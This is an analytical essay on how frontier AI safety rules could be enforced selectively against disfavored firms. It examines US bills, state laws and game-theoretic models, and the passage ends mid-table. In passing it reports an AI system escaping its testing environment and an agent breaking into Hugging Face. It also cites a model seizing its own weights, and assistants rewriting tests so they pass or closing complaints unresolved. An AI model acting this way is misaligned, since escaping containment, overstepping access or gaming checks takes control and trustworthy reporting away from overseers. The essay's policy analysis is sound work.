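# How AI safety rules would work if enforced only against disfavored firms

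## The question, the four kinds of rule and the method of the test

Selective enforcement of AI safety rules means applying them to some AI companies and not others for reasons unrelated to the risk their models pose. Suppose that companies A and B each release a model that gives an untrained person the same serious help with making a biological weapon. A statute lets the government order such a model off the market. The government orders A to withdraw its model but leaves B's alone, because A's chief executive publicly criticized the president and B's did not. The order against A may be lawful, since A's model is dangerous and the statute covers it. But anyone who wanted that help from A's model can still get it from B's, so the public gains almost no safety, and every other company has learned that criticizing the president can lead to an order like the one against A.

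Most proposals for AI safety rules assume that officials will apply them evenly. Without that assumption, we have to ask how an executive could use each rule to hurt one company or protect another. "Executive" here means a president or government of any party and the agencies they direct, not the legislature or the courts. A disfavored firm is a company that officials want to punish or pressure for reasons other than the risk its models pose. The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A covered developer is a company to which a given safety law applies.

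### Forms of selective enforcement

The most visible form is punishing one violator among many. For example, ten developers file a required report late, and the agency fines only the one that is suing the government. Punishment provoked by protected speech or a lawsuit is usually called retaliation. Sparing a friend is much harder to see, because non-enforcement, a decision not to apply a rule, produces no order and often no document. An agency can also delay. If a company needs permission to release a model, an official who never answers the application harms it nearly as much as one who refuses, and never has to defend a refusal. An official can also threaten a company by letting it know that a safety review might go badly unless it changes its position on some unrelated matter. If the company gives way, a court has no order to examine.

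From outside, ordinary priority-setting can look just like selective enforcement against disfavored firms. An agency with six inspectors and forty suspected violations must postpone most of them, and a sensible agency starts with the worst. It may also deliberately choose a famous company, because an example deters best when everyone has heard of the firm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, lists deterrence through public announcements among the aims of enforcement.

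Setting priorities differs from selective enforcement in the reason for choosing a case. Let *v* stand for everything relevant to the rule's purpose, such as the severity of the violation, the capability of the model and the firm's past record. Let *s* stand for the firm's standing with the officials in charge. The agency acts on a case with probability *p*(*v*, *s*), which is below 1 because it has few staff. If *p* depends only on *v*, the agency is setting priorities. If *p* changes with *s* while *v* stays the same, the agency is enforcing selectively. A simple test is whether swapping the names of the two firms would change the decision.

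Nobody can run that swap on a real case, and *v* and *s* often go together. The largest developer, for example, may also be the most outspoken. An official can also choose a reasonable criterion because of whom it will hit, for instance by starting with companies that have many foreign customers when A is the only one that does. To help tell the cases apart, an outsider can check whether the agency published its order of priority before it knew which firms would come first, and whether it went on to the remaining firms when it had the staff. If a government orders A's model off the market on Monday and B's on Thursday, the delay is probably due to workload.

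### What the four kinds of rule are for

The case for regulating frontier models rests on real dangers, which remain even if the rules could be abused. Anderljung and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that developers find it hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and that capabilities spread fast. Their example of the last problem is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites.

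Licensing is a rule that nobody may train or release a model without official permission. It is meant to prevent harm that no later penalty can undo, since a fine does little about a model that thousands of people have already copied. Anderljung and colleagues point to aviation, power generation, drug manufacture and banking, where firms need permission first. To get a license to deploy a model, a developer would have to prove that it had met a set of safety standards. They also consider a license to develop, because thieves can take a model before its release and companies use new models internally long before the public sees them. In 2023 they thought licensing was right only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the risks have since arrived. His *Policy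 on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft. Amodei has a stake in the matter, because such rules would cover his company, which has itself been in dispute with the US government in 2026.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (FLOP) or dollars, above which duties apply. Nobody can reliably predict which new models will be dangerous, and a rule that waited for proof would often come too late, but a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. The usual American figure is 10^26 operations. Many bills, including the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress, add a test of revenue or spending to exempt small firms. Rep. Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act on this ground in a press release from the Office of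 Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Better data and algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so someone must have the power to revise the threshold.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified failures or harms within a deadline. It addresses the danger that regulators mostly do not see the thefts, near misses and strange behavior that developers see inside their own systems. One developer's report may also expose a weakness that its rivals share. Rep. Erin Houchin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, gave an example in the same announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. She said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week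 and reached systems it was never meant to access.

Withdrawal power is the authority to order a released model restricted, suspended or shut down. It addresses dangers discovered after release, which the other rules can miss. Users discover abilities that the developer's tests missed, and new tools or further training can make an old model more capable. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments after deployment, and Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. The power works best on models that run on the developer's own computers. Once the weights are public, an order can stop the developer from distributing them further but cannot recall existing copies. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to act quickly.

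### What is law and what is only proposed

As of December 2026, several American states have laws that set compute thresholds and require incident reporting, while licensing and a withdrawal power written for AI exist in the United States only as proposals. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, finds that all three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

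The state bills advanced by leaving out the stronger powers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and finds that the modest bills passed and the heavy ones failed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include that requirement. The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, covers more models than any of the state laws because its thresholds are lower and officials can designate smaller models directly.

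Congress has passed none of the federal frontier bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, describes three serious proposals: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would set up full licensing.

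Several older or narrower bills are also pending:

- The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also before the U.S. Congress, would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it took part in an Energy Department testing program. The bill was still in a Senate committee in March 2026, when Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported fresh support for it.
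- The July version of the FRONTIER Act and a separate incident-reporting bill went to House committees in the summer, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), two entries in a database of bills, record.
- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would require certain entities to keep a technical means of shutting down certain technology.

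The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that it has not passed by then will have to start again.

Government practice has gone further than the statutes. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which developers may show the government their models before release, and CSIS stresses that it is voluntary. Yet Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, and they report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The remark is a journalist's aside, not a legal finding. But if it is right, American developers already need something close to a license, and no statute sets out who grants it, on what grounds, or what a company can do if refused.

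### The five questions

Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four named risks and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The test for whether a rule has such protection keeps its text fixed and changes the motive of the official enforcing it. It compares an official who cares only about safety with one who wants to hurt firm A and help firm B, and uses five questions to show how much the results differ.

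1. *Who decides that the rule is triggered?* A cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss is easier to direct than a commission with fixed terms or a court.
2. *On what evidence?* A count of training operations leaves less room for invention than a finding that a risk is "unacceptable".
3. *How fast does the harm fall on the firm?* A frontier model earns much of its money before a rival releases something better, so an order that takes effect at once can do its damage before anyone reviews it.
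4. *Who can reverse the decision?* The main answer is judicial review, a court's power to examine an official act and set it aside. Much depends on whether the court can also grant a stay, a pause in the order while the challenge goes on.
5. *Who can act if the executive does nothing?* A court that cancels the order against A has done nothing about B. Only someone else with the power to enforce the rule, such as a state or a private plaintiff, can reach a firm that the executive is protecting.

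Under one imaginary statute, a secretary may withdraw any model that the secretary judges to pose an unacceptable risk. The order takes effect the same day, and no court may review it for ninety days. Under a second, an independent laboratory runs a published test on every model above a compute threshold. A model that fails must come off the market within fourteen days unless a court grants a stay, and any state may sue over a failed model that the federal government ignores. An honest official would remove both A's model and B's under either statute. A hostile official could remove only A's under the first statute by signing one document. Under the second, the official would have to corrupt the laboratory or hide B's result, and any state might still sue.

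Under the second statute, both models stay available for up to two more weeks, or longer if a judge grants a stay. That delay could matter a great deal if someone is using them to build a weapon. Most protections against a hostile official also slow down an honest one, so a rule has to be tested with both. A design that stops every abuse by making action impossible has failed as a safety rule.

Each of the following sections covers one kind of evidence. Theory can explain why uneven enforcement gives an official power over firms, but not how often officials use that power. Reading bills and laws closely shows what an official could lawfully do, which may be far more than any official would try. The American disputes of 2026 involve actual AI companies and orders, but the facts are recent and the two sides disagree about motive. Earlier American cases have fuller records, but they come from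 other industries, and the best-known ones are known because someone was caught. Other countries offer longer histories of neutral rules being used against chosen targets, often under weaker courts than those in the United States. Statistical studies can detect favoritism across thousands of decisions without proving the motive for any single one, and their data will not include threats that worked. Court doctrine sets out what a targeted firm must prove, but reveals little about firms that gave in without suing. Experience with private lawsuits, independent enforcers and expiry dates comes almost entirely from outside AI, where products change more slowly and a year's delay does less harm.

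## Theory: why unequal enforcement gives power, and whether a statute adds to it

An official can change what a company does without issuing an order against it. Suppose that an official lets company A know that its new model may face a withdrawal order unless A drops a lawsuit against the government. A will compare what the lawsuit is worth with what it expects to lose by refusing. Let *C* be the cost of the concession, *p* the chance that refusing brings an order that A would otherwise escape, *L* the loss for each day the order is in force, and *T* the number of days until someone lifts it. A company that cares only about money gives way when

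*C* < *p* × *L* × *T*

With invented figures of *p* = 0.3 and *L* = $30 million, A's expected loss is $180 million if a court can lift the order in 20 days and $1.62 billion if that takes 180 days. A company whose lawsuit is worth $500 million would refuse in the first case and give way in the second, switching at about 56 days. To make a $1.62 billion threat against a company that can get relief in 20 days, the official would need an order that cost it $270 million a day. The speed of relief therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, and a law that caps fines but lets a withdrawal order stand for six months leaves most of the threat in place.

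The formula is a simplification. Customers who leave during the order may never come back, so the loss can continue after a court lifts the order. A company may also refuse on principle, or because it thinks that giving in once will lead to a second demand. And *p* is the company's guess, which officials can influence. If they punish A in public, companies B, C and D will raise their estimates of *p* without the government taking further action.

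A threat that works also saves the official the work of drafting an order and persuading a judge. If every company complies when threatened, the official may never issue an order.

The risk to each company also depends on what the others do. Suppose an agency has the staff for one order a year, and ten companies face the same demand. Giving in would cost a company $200 million, and an order would cost its target $600 million. If all ten refuse, each has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the order, for an expected loss of $60 million. If nine give in, the tenth can expect to lose nearly $600 million by refusing. All ten are therefore better off refusing together, but a company that expects the others to give in is better off giving in too.

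### Why the spared firm stays silent

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats respect for rights as a coordination problem of this kind. In its game, a ruler can abuse one group of citizens and survive as long as the other group does not join the resistance. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) assigns numerical payoffs to a version of the game, and these payoffs also fit two rival AI companies.

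Suppose the executive branch, without a good reason, orders company A to take its model off the market. A loses $600 million, and company B gains $100 million because some of A's customers move to B. Challenging the order costs a company $100 million whether or not the challenge succeeds, and it succeeds only if both companies challenge the order.

| | B stays silent | B challenges the order |
|---|---|---|
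| **A accepts the order** | A −6, B +1 | A −6, B 0 |
| **A challenges the order** | A −7, B +1 | A −1, B −1 |

B does better by staying silent whatever A does. A can see this, so it accepts the order and loses 6 rather than fight alone and lose 7. If the executive had targeted both companies at once, each would have lost 6 by accepting and only 1 by joining a successful challenge, so both would have had a reason to fight. An official who wants to get away with an abuse therefore does better by targeting only one company.

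In a single dispute, B gains by staying silent whenever it profits from A's trouble or would have to pay for a challenge. Over a longer period, B also has to consider whether it will be next. Staying silent is worth 2 to B now, because B gains 1 and avoids losing 1. If silence leads, with probability *q*, to a later order that costs B 6, B should join A's challenge when 6*q* is greater than 2, or *q* is above one third. Weingast's own solution is to repeat the game forever, with a ruler who gets away with one abuse then abusing both groups in every later round. Cason and Mui calculate that, with the payoffs above, each side will resist if it values a dollar in the next round at more than 25 cents today.

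Cason and Mui argue that the ruler can respond to B's helping A by making peace with A and turning on B, which Weingast overlooked. B then has to hope that A will help in return. They tested this with 378 students, who played the game repeatedly for money in groups of one leader and two others. One set of eight-round games, in which the leader mostly kept up the abuse, included nine where only the spared player resisted in the first round. The leader turned on that player in eight of those nine. After the first ten rounds of each session, 95.5 percent of abuses targeted one player rather than both. Repeating the game reduced abuse, but leaders still tried it at least half the time.

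Players resisted more often when they could privately tell each other what they intended to do, and the spared player's message mattered most. Spared players also resisted more when the experimenters reshuffled the labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted before. A trade association might protect companies in a similar way by challenging an order without revealing which members had asked it to. Resistance by the spared player often succeeded. In 30 of the eight-round games that settled into no abuse, the leader had earlier tried to abuse one player, and the spared player had resisted in 26 of those 30.

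These were students who typically earned less than US$50 each, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real company would resist. Companies also decide as groups, but Cason and Mui found the same rates of abuse and resistance in a separate experiment that replaced every individual with a group.

A bigger difference is that the students had no court. In the game, A cannot win without B. A working court can set the order aside on A's suit alone, and if it does so quickly, A loses little more than the cost of the case. Judicial review therefore matters partly because it lets the victim win without a competitor's help. B could still help as a witness, for instance by testifying that its own model has the same flaw and that nobody has ordered B to withdraw it.

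Companies may need government power over AI, so they cannot escape the problem by opposing all of it. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes how a group of powerful people wants to stop the state from abusing its power but also relies on the state to discipline members who break ranks. For example, companies A and B might both want a regulator strong enough to stop company C from releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

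### How officials come to have a choice of targets

When a rule is narrow, a company can protect itself by obeying it. Nobody could do this in the Russia of the 1990s, according to *Unwritten rules* by the sociologist Alena Ledeneva (2001). Laws contradicted each other, and the nominal taxes on a business could add up to more than its revenue. Nearly everyone was breaking some law, and the state could not punish them all, so officials chose whom to punish for reasons that had nothing to do with the law. Ledeneva calls this "suspended punishment", because everyone stays free until an official decides otherwise. Officials could enforce a written rule against someone who had broken an unwritten one, such as a rule to stay out of politics, so it was more important to follow the unwritten rules.

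An AI safety law could have this effect by accident. For example, it might require developers to report "any unexpected model behavior" within 72 hours. A popular model holds millions of conversations a day, and users will constantly see it do things its developer did not expect. Every developer would break the law in its first week. An official who wanted to punish A could then cite a real violation, and A could lower *p* only by pleasing the official.

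Ledeneva doubts that improving the written rules is enough to solve the problem. In her account, people treat each new rule as one more obstacle to get around, and the unwritten rules change in response. That finding comes from a country with weak courts and widespread tax evasion, so it may not hold in the United States. But the two countries may differ only in degree, since *Concluding remarks to Volume 2* (Barsukova and Ledeneva, 2018) notes that every country has informal practices.

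The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, who fled Berlin in 1938, described a far more extreme case in *The Dual State* (1941). In Nazi Germany, he argued, a "normative state" of statutes and courts still settled ordinary business disputes, while a "prerogative state" acted without legal limits against anyone the regime considered an enemy. The regime decided which of the two handled each case. A much milder government could also follow the law in nearly every case and ignore it in a few. A company that has won many routine disputes with an agency therefore still knows little about how the agency would treat it in a case where the president takes a personal interest.

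Officials may also find leverage over a firm outside the laws written for its industry. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes a "chokepoint state" that governs this way. A chokepoint is a point in a network that others have to pass through, such as the supply of advanced chips or federal funding. In Heath's account, the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling chokepoints, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Heath adds that earlier administrations used the same techniques, as Biden's did with export controls on chips.

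Heath also explains why leading companies might welcome this. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models gives "trusted partners" early access to new models but does not define who qualifies. A company confident of its influence in the White House may gain more from such an arrangement than from a general law, because it can help shape the terms and keep smaller rivals out. In the payoff table, such a reward might raise B's gain from 1 to 3. B would then stay silent unless it thought its chance of being next was above two thirds. Heath's main evidence is that AI executives reacted mildly to the order. This is weak support, since some of them may have agreed with it.

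### The prediction that new powers will arm the executive

Some opponents of AI licensing expect officials to use it against companies they dislike. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that an agency with the power to approve models would probably punish politically disfavored companies, much as the Food and Drug Administration could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. Cato thinks the risk is especially high for AI because models produce speech. An official who dislikes a model's answers about the president could call the model unsafe.

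In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that new technologies rarely need new statutes. General law on fraud, contracts and injuries already covers most of the harm they do, and it applies to everyone, whether or not the government likes them. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology bring biased enforcement and let the largest companies shape the rules. Relying on general law has an advantage here, because no official chooses the defendant when a person harmed by a model sues its developer. But such a suit comes after the harm, so it is of little use against a harm as severe as an epidemic.

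*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026, American Enterprise Institute) also opposes licensing, though for reasons unrelated to political targeting. It argues that nobody can certify a model as safe the way a regulator certifies a drug, because a model can behave in too many ways. It also argues that a license would give the public false confidence, and that its cost would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from startups. This strengthens Cato's case considerably, because if licensing adds little safety, even a small risk of abuse is enough reason to reject it.

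If these critics are right, AI bills should contain broad powers that a hostile official could use lawfully. The history of other industries should show that officials pressured companies mainly through licenses and approvals, and began soon after they got the power to do so. Companies that need no permission should be freer to criticize the government. The prediction would be in doubt if the worst pressure came through older laws unrelated to AI, because refusing to pass an AI law would not protect anyone from those laws.

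### The prediction that a statute would confine the executive

Supporters of a statute answer that the executive already has the power. They point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, citing national security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can impose a license requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without publishing a rule for comment. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible on its face and the facts unclear. He argues that Congress has to provide standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

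Adam Conner takes the same view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that every other developer now knows what can happen to a company that refuses a "voluntary" request. He wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Amodei, who calls for protection against favoritism, also belongs in this group.

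Some opponents of licensing partly agree. They reject an "FDA for AI" but would accept a law that mainly restricts officials. Cato calls the improvised system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because a formal process would at least give public reasons and a chance to appeal, and it urges Congress to legislate. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a newsletter article, also opposes licensing but prefers a statute with clear standards to unexplained export controls. The article predicts that companies will delay new models if they cannot tell what will trigger the next order. Cato returned to the subject in October with *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), which argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

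A clear statute might also make it easier for B to speak up. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) studies how people can enforce rules together without a central authority. It concludes that they need a shared standard for what counts as a violation, and that the standard must be public, clear, stable and general. If a statute allowed a withdrawal order only after a model had failed a published test, B and everyone else could see at once that an order without a failed test was illegal. A statute that allowed an order against any "unacceptable risk" would give them no such standard. Even a clear limit works only if officials have a reason to obey it. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) studies this problem in constitutions.

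A new power does not automatically replace the old ones, and this is the weak point in the case for a statute. An official who has several powers can threaten a company with whichever has the largest *p* × *L* × *T*, so adding a power can never reduce the largest available threat. Suppose an export-control order takes 180 days to overturn and a new statutory order takes 20. With the figures used earlier, an official with only the new power could threaten A with a loss of $180 million, but one with both powers can still threaten a loss of $1.62 billion. To reduce that threat, the statute has to close off the older power for AI models or put the same limits on it. Conner sees this and wants the limits to apply "regardless of the authority used".

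If this view is right, the heaviest pressure will have come through old, broad powers with no clear standards. Companies should win more often, and sooner, where a statute sets a specific test and a deadline. The prediction would fail if officials kept using the old powers after Congress passed a narrower one, or if they abused the narrow one just as easily.

### The prediction that preventing every abuse costs too much safety

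In *Optimal Abuse of Power* (2015), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that a government should accept some abuse of power, because eliminating the last of it would do more harm than good. He therefore rejects the idea that a good constitution makes abuse as rare as possible. He is writing about modern government in general, not about AI.

He gives three reasons. Preventing abuse takes inspectors, prosecutors and judges, who cost money and can abuse their own powers. A government too weak to abuse its power is also too weak to stop private companies from abusing theirs. And the economy now changes too fast for legislatures, so they have to let the executive act quickly and accept more mistakes. A government that never abused its power, he writes, "will do too little, do it too amateurishly, and do it too slowly". He uses "optimal" to mean only that reformers should keep making changes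 that do more good than harm, and stop when none are left.

Vermeule's reasoning applies directly to *T*, because quick relief for a company with a safe model is also quick relief for a company with a dangerous one. Suppose a law requires two weeks' notice before any withdrawal order, and officials attempt ten orders, eight honest and two abusive. The notice gives the two victims time to stop the orders in court, which saves them $500 million each, or $1 billion in all. If two more weeks of a dangerous model cost the public $50 million on average, the eight delays cost $400 million, and the notice is worth having. It is no longer worth having if that average exceeds $125 million. A 1 percent chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage would bring the average to $1 billion.

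But the example probably understates the harm of abuse, because it includes only the two victims' losses. Every other company sees what happened to them and raises its estimate of *p*, and some will make concessions that nobody hears about. Vermeule mostly treats abuse as a steady harm that comes with government. Abuse that silences critics is worse, since critics are most likely to expose the next abuse.

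Vermeule also admits that the evidence is unclear on whether strict court review makes agencies slow to update their rules, as many lawyers believe. He still thinks that companies can exploit such review by suing simply to delay the government.

If he is right, the record should show honest regulators who acted too late because of procedures meant to restrain dishonest ones, and people harmed by the delay. Abuses should be few compared with the harms that quick action prevented, and watchdogs should occasionally have abused their own powers. The evidence would count against him if some protections worked and had almost no drawbacks. For example, a law could require regulators to publish their reasons on the day of an order, or make the order expire after thirty days unless a judge extends it. Neither rule need delay the order.

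## Licensing and withdrawal powers: what the texts would allow

The wording of the law would determine how long an order could last and who could lift it. An official with a grudge against company A would look in it for terms that fit almost any model and for ways to act before a judge could intervene. Frazier argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown and when one would be justified.

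### Refusal, conditions and delay

If an official refuses firm A a license, A can challenge the decision. Someone has to sign the refusal, usually with reasons, and may have to explain why firm B got a license for a similar model.

Conditions are harder to challenge. An agency could approve A's model only for customers on a government list, or only with monitoring that makes every answer slower and more expensive. Some such conditions are good safety practice, since a model too dangerous for the public may be safe for vetted laboratories to use, so an abusive condition can look sensible. A company eager to launch may also accept a condition rather than spend months in court, which makes it harder to sue over the terms later. But the condition is in writing, so a judge or a journalist can compare it with the conditions on B's model.

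The agency can delay an application without issuing any document. Suppose that A's new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day until a rival catches up 120 days later. A refusal would cost A $1.2 billion, and leaving the application unanswered for 90 days would cost it $900 million. The agency's staff can ask for one more test and then ask about the results. Each request may look reasonable, because new models do raise new questions. If A sues and a judge agrees that the wait has been too long, the judge will usually order the agency to decide, and the agency can then refuse.

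A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when the agency misses it. If the application is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. If it is treated as refused, A can appeal but has no stated reasons to challenge.

Even the present voluntary system would let officials delay some companies more than others. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the June 2026 executive order asked companies for access to their models up to 30 days before wider release. Officials could use all 30 days for company A and finish with company B in three. Company A could legally release its model anyway, but it would have to consider what the government might do next.

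### S. 2938: a ban on release with no approval step

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 in the U.S. Congress, a developer could not release an advanced system without joining the Energy Department's testing program and handing over, on request, any materials "necessary to carry out the program", which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Breaking either rule would cost at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

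This differs from a license because nobody approves the release, and even a terrible test result does not block it. An honest official who learned that A's model could help people make biological weapons could report the danger but could not use this bill to stop the release. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no formal power of oversight, but still calls the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation.

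A hostile official would use the requests against A. The bill does not define participation, limit the number of requests or give a company a set time to answer them. The official could ask B for a short summary and A for every file it used in training, and then ask A for more. While any request was outstanding, the official could argue that A was out of compliance and could not release anything.

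The same move might work against a model already on sale, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access to a system. If A could not meet a Friday deadline, continuing its ordinary service on Saturday would arguably be illegal. The testing duty would then work as a withdrawal power, although the bill contains no explicit one. Because the program's tests are classified, A might be unable to show the public that its model had done as well as B's.

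The bill has no clause on hearings or court review, and it does not specify who imposes the fine. A would have to rely on the general law that governs federal agencies. A could argue in court that a request went beyond what the program needed, but it would risk the daily fine and possibly a ban on its product while it argued.

A register can list developers without giving the government this kind of leverage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a large developer to file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a fee before operating a frontier model. No official would have to approve the statement, and the penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day.

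### Anthropic's proposal for a blocking power

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks for a government agency that could block or deter the release of dangerous models. The agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
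- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further models from the developer until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also describes three safeguards. The first would make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary measure could take effect first, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The second would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The third would require fast court review and equal treatment of equally capable models: "No developer may be advantaged or disadvantaged" for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities.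 This equal-treatment requirement comes close to a rule that swapping the names of two companies must not change the decision. None of the three bills examined here has anything like it. Anthropic has an interest in such limits because the agency would regulate it, but its rivals would get the same protection.

However, Anthropic presents all of this as a set of options, so legislators could adopt the blocking power with one safeguard and leave out the others. The framework does not name an agency or call for one that is independent of the president. It leaves open how long a temporary measure could last and who would carry the burden of proof. It also bars favors to B without giving anyone a way to contest them. A could challenge a remedy against itself, but if the agency spared B, there would be no remedy against B for anyone to challenge.

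A hostile official working under this framework would probably challenge A's evaluator without claiming that A's models are dangerous. The official could claim that the evaluator had too little time, which is one of the listed violations, and ask for a ban on A's next models. Limiting the agency to the listed violations would not prevent this. Clear standards for evaluators would help, and Anthropic suggests them, but it also suggests that the agency could instead judge each evaluator's qualifications case by case. Requiring the agency to sue would help more, because A could then show a judge, before any ban took effect, that B had used the same evaluator for the same number of days.

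### H.R. 9917: the AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It is still in committee, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the shutdown power as covering systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the power in the bill is much wider.

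The bill before the U.S. Congress would let the secretary of homeland security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The president can dismiss all four officials. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require the secretary to give the company a hearing or a written explanation before issuing the order.

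Some covered incidents are serious, such as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, but others require no harm. One of these is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples, such as a model that gets hold of its own weights without permission, follow the word "including", so they do not limit the definition. A coding assistant meant to fix a program may rewrite the program's tests so that they pass, and a customer service agent meant to solve problems may learn to close complaints without solving them. Any widely used model probably does something of this kind every day. The secretary could truthfully find an incident at every large developer and then choose which one to punish, as Russian officials could in Ledeneva's account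 of the 1990s.

The definition may also be too narrow for an honest official. Suppose A's model reliably helps people make a biological weapon when they ask. It is hard to find a covered incident, because the model is doing what its user wants, it hides nothing, and nobody has died yet. The bill reacts to incidents that have occurred, but most of the danger here is still to come.

An incident from July shows how much discretion the definition leaves to officials. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to outsiders. An official could spare a company in that position by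 calling the whole event a test, or try to punish it by arguing that the test ended when the agent attacked someone else's computers. The model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to punishing the company.

Once the secretary has found an incident, the order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This is the bill's main limit on the secretary, and it would give a court a reason to strike down a total shutdown over a trivial fault. But the incident need not be recent, so the secretary could cite a fault that A repaired a year ago, and A would have to argue that a shutdown was no longer proportionate.

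An order could require a company to cut off a particular account or user that the secretary identifies as a risk. The real target could therefore be one of A's customers, such as a newspaper that uses A's model to search leaked documents. The secretary would still need a covered incident, but the newspaper could not ask for reconsideration under the bill, which gives that right only to the company that received the order.

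The order has no end date. The bill does not require the secretary to lift it once A has fixed the fault, or to tell A what would be enough. An official could therefore keep A's model offline without saying which concession would bring it back.

### A timeline for a company wrongly targeted

Suppose the secretary orders A to shut down its main model over a minor fault that B's model shares. A loses $30 million for each day the model is offline, the same invented figure as before.

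| Day | What happens under H.R. 9917 | A's loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order arrives. A shuts the model down, notifies users, preserves the weights and confirms to the secretary that it has complied. | $0 |
| 1 | A can ask the secretary to reconsider, and it can also go to court. Asking the secretary does not pause the order. | $30 million |
| 2 | The 48 hours for requesting reconsideration run out. | $60 million |
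| 7 | If A asked on day 2, the secretary's five days to answer are over. Silence counts as a refusal. | $210 million |
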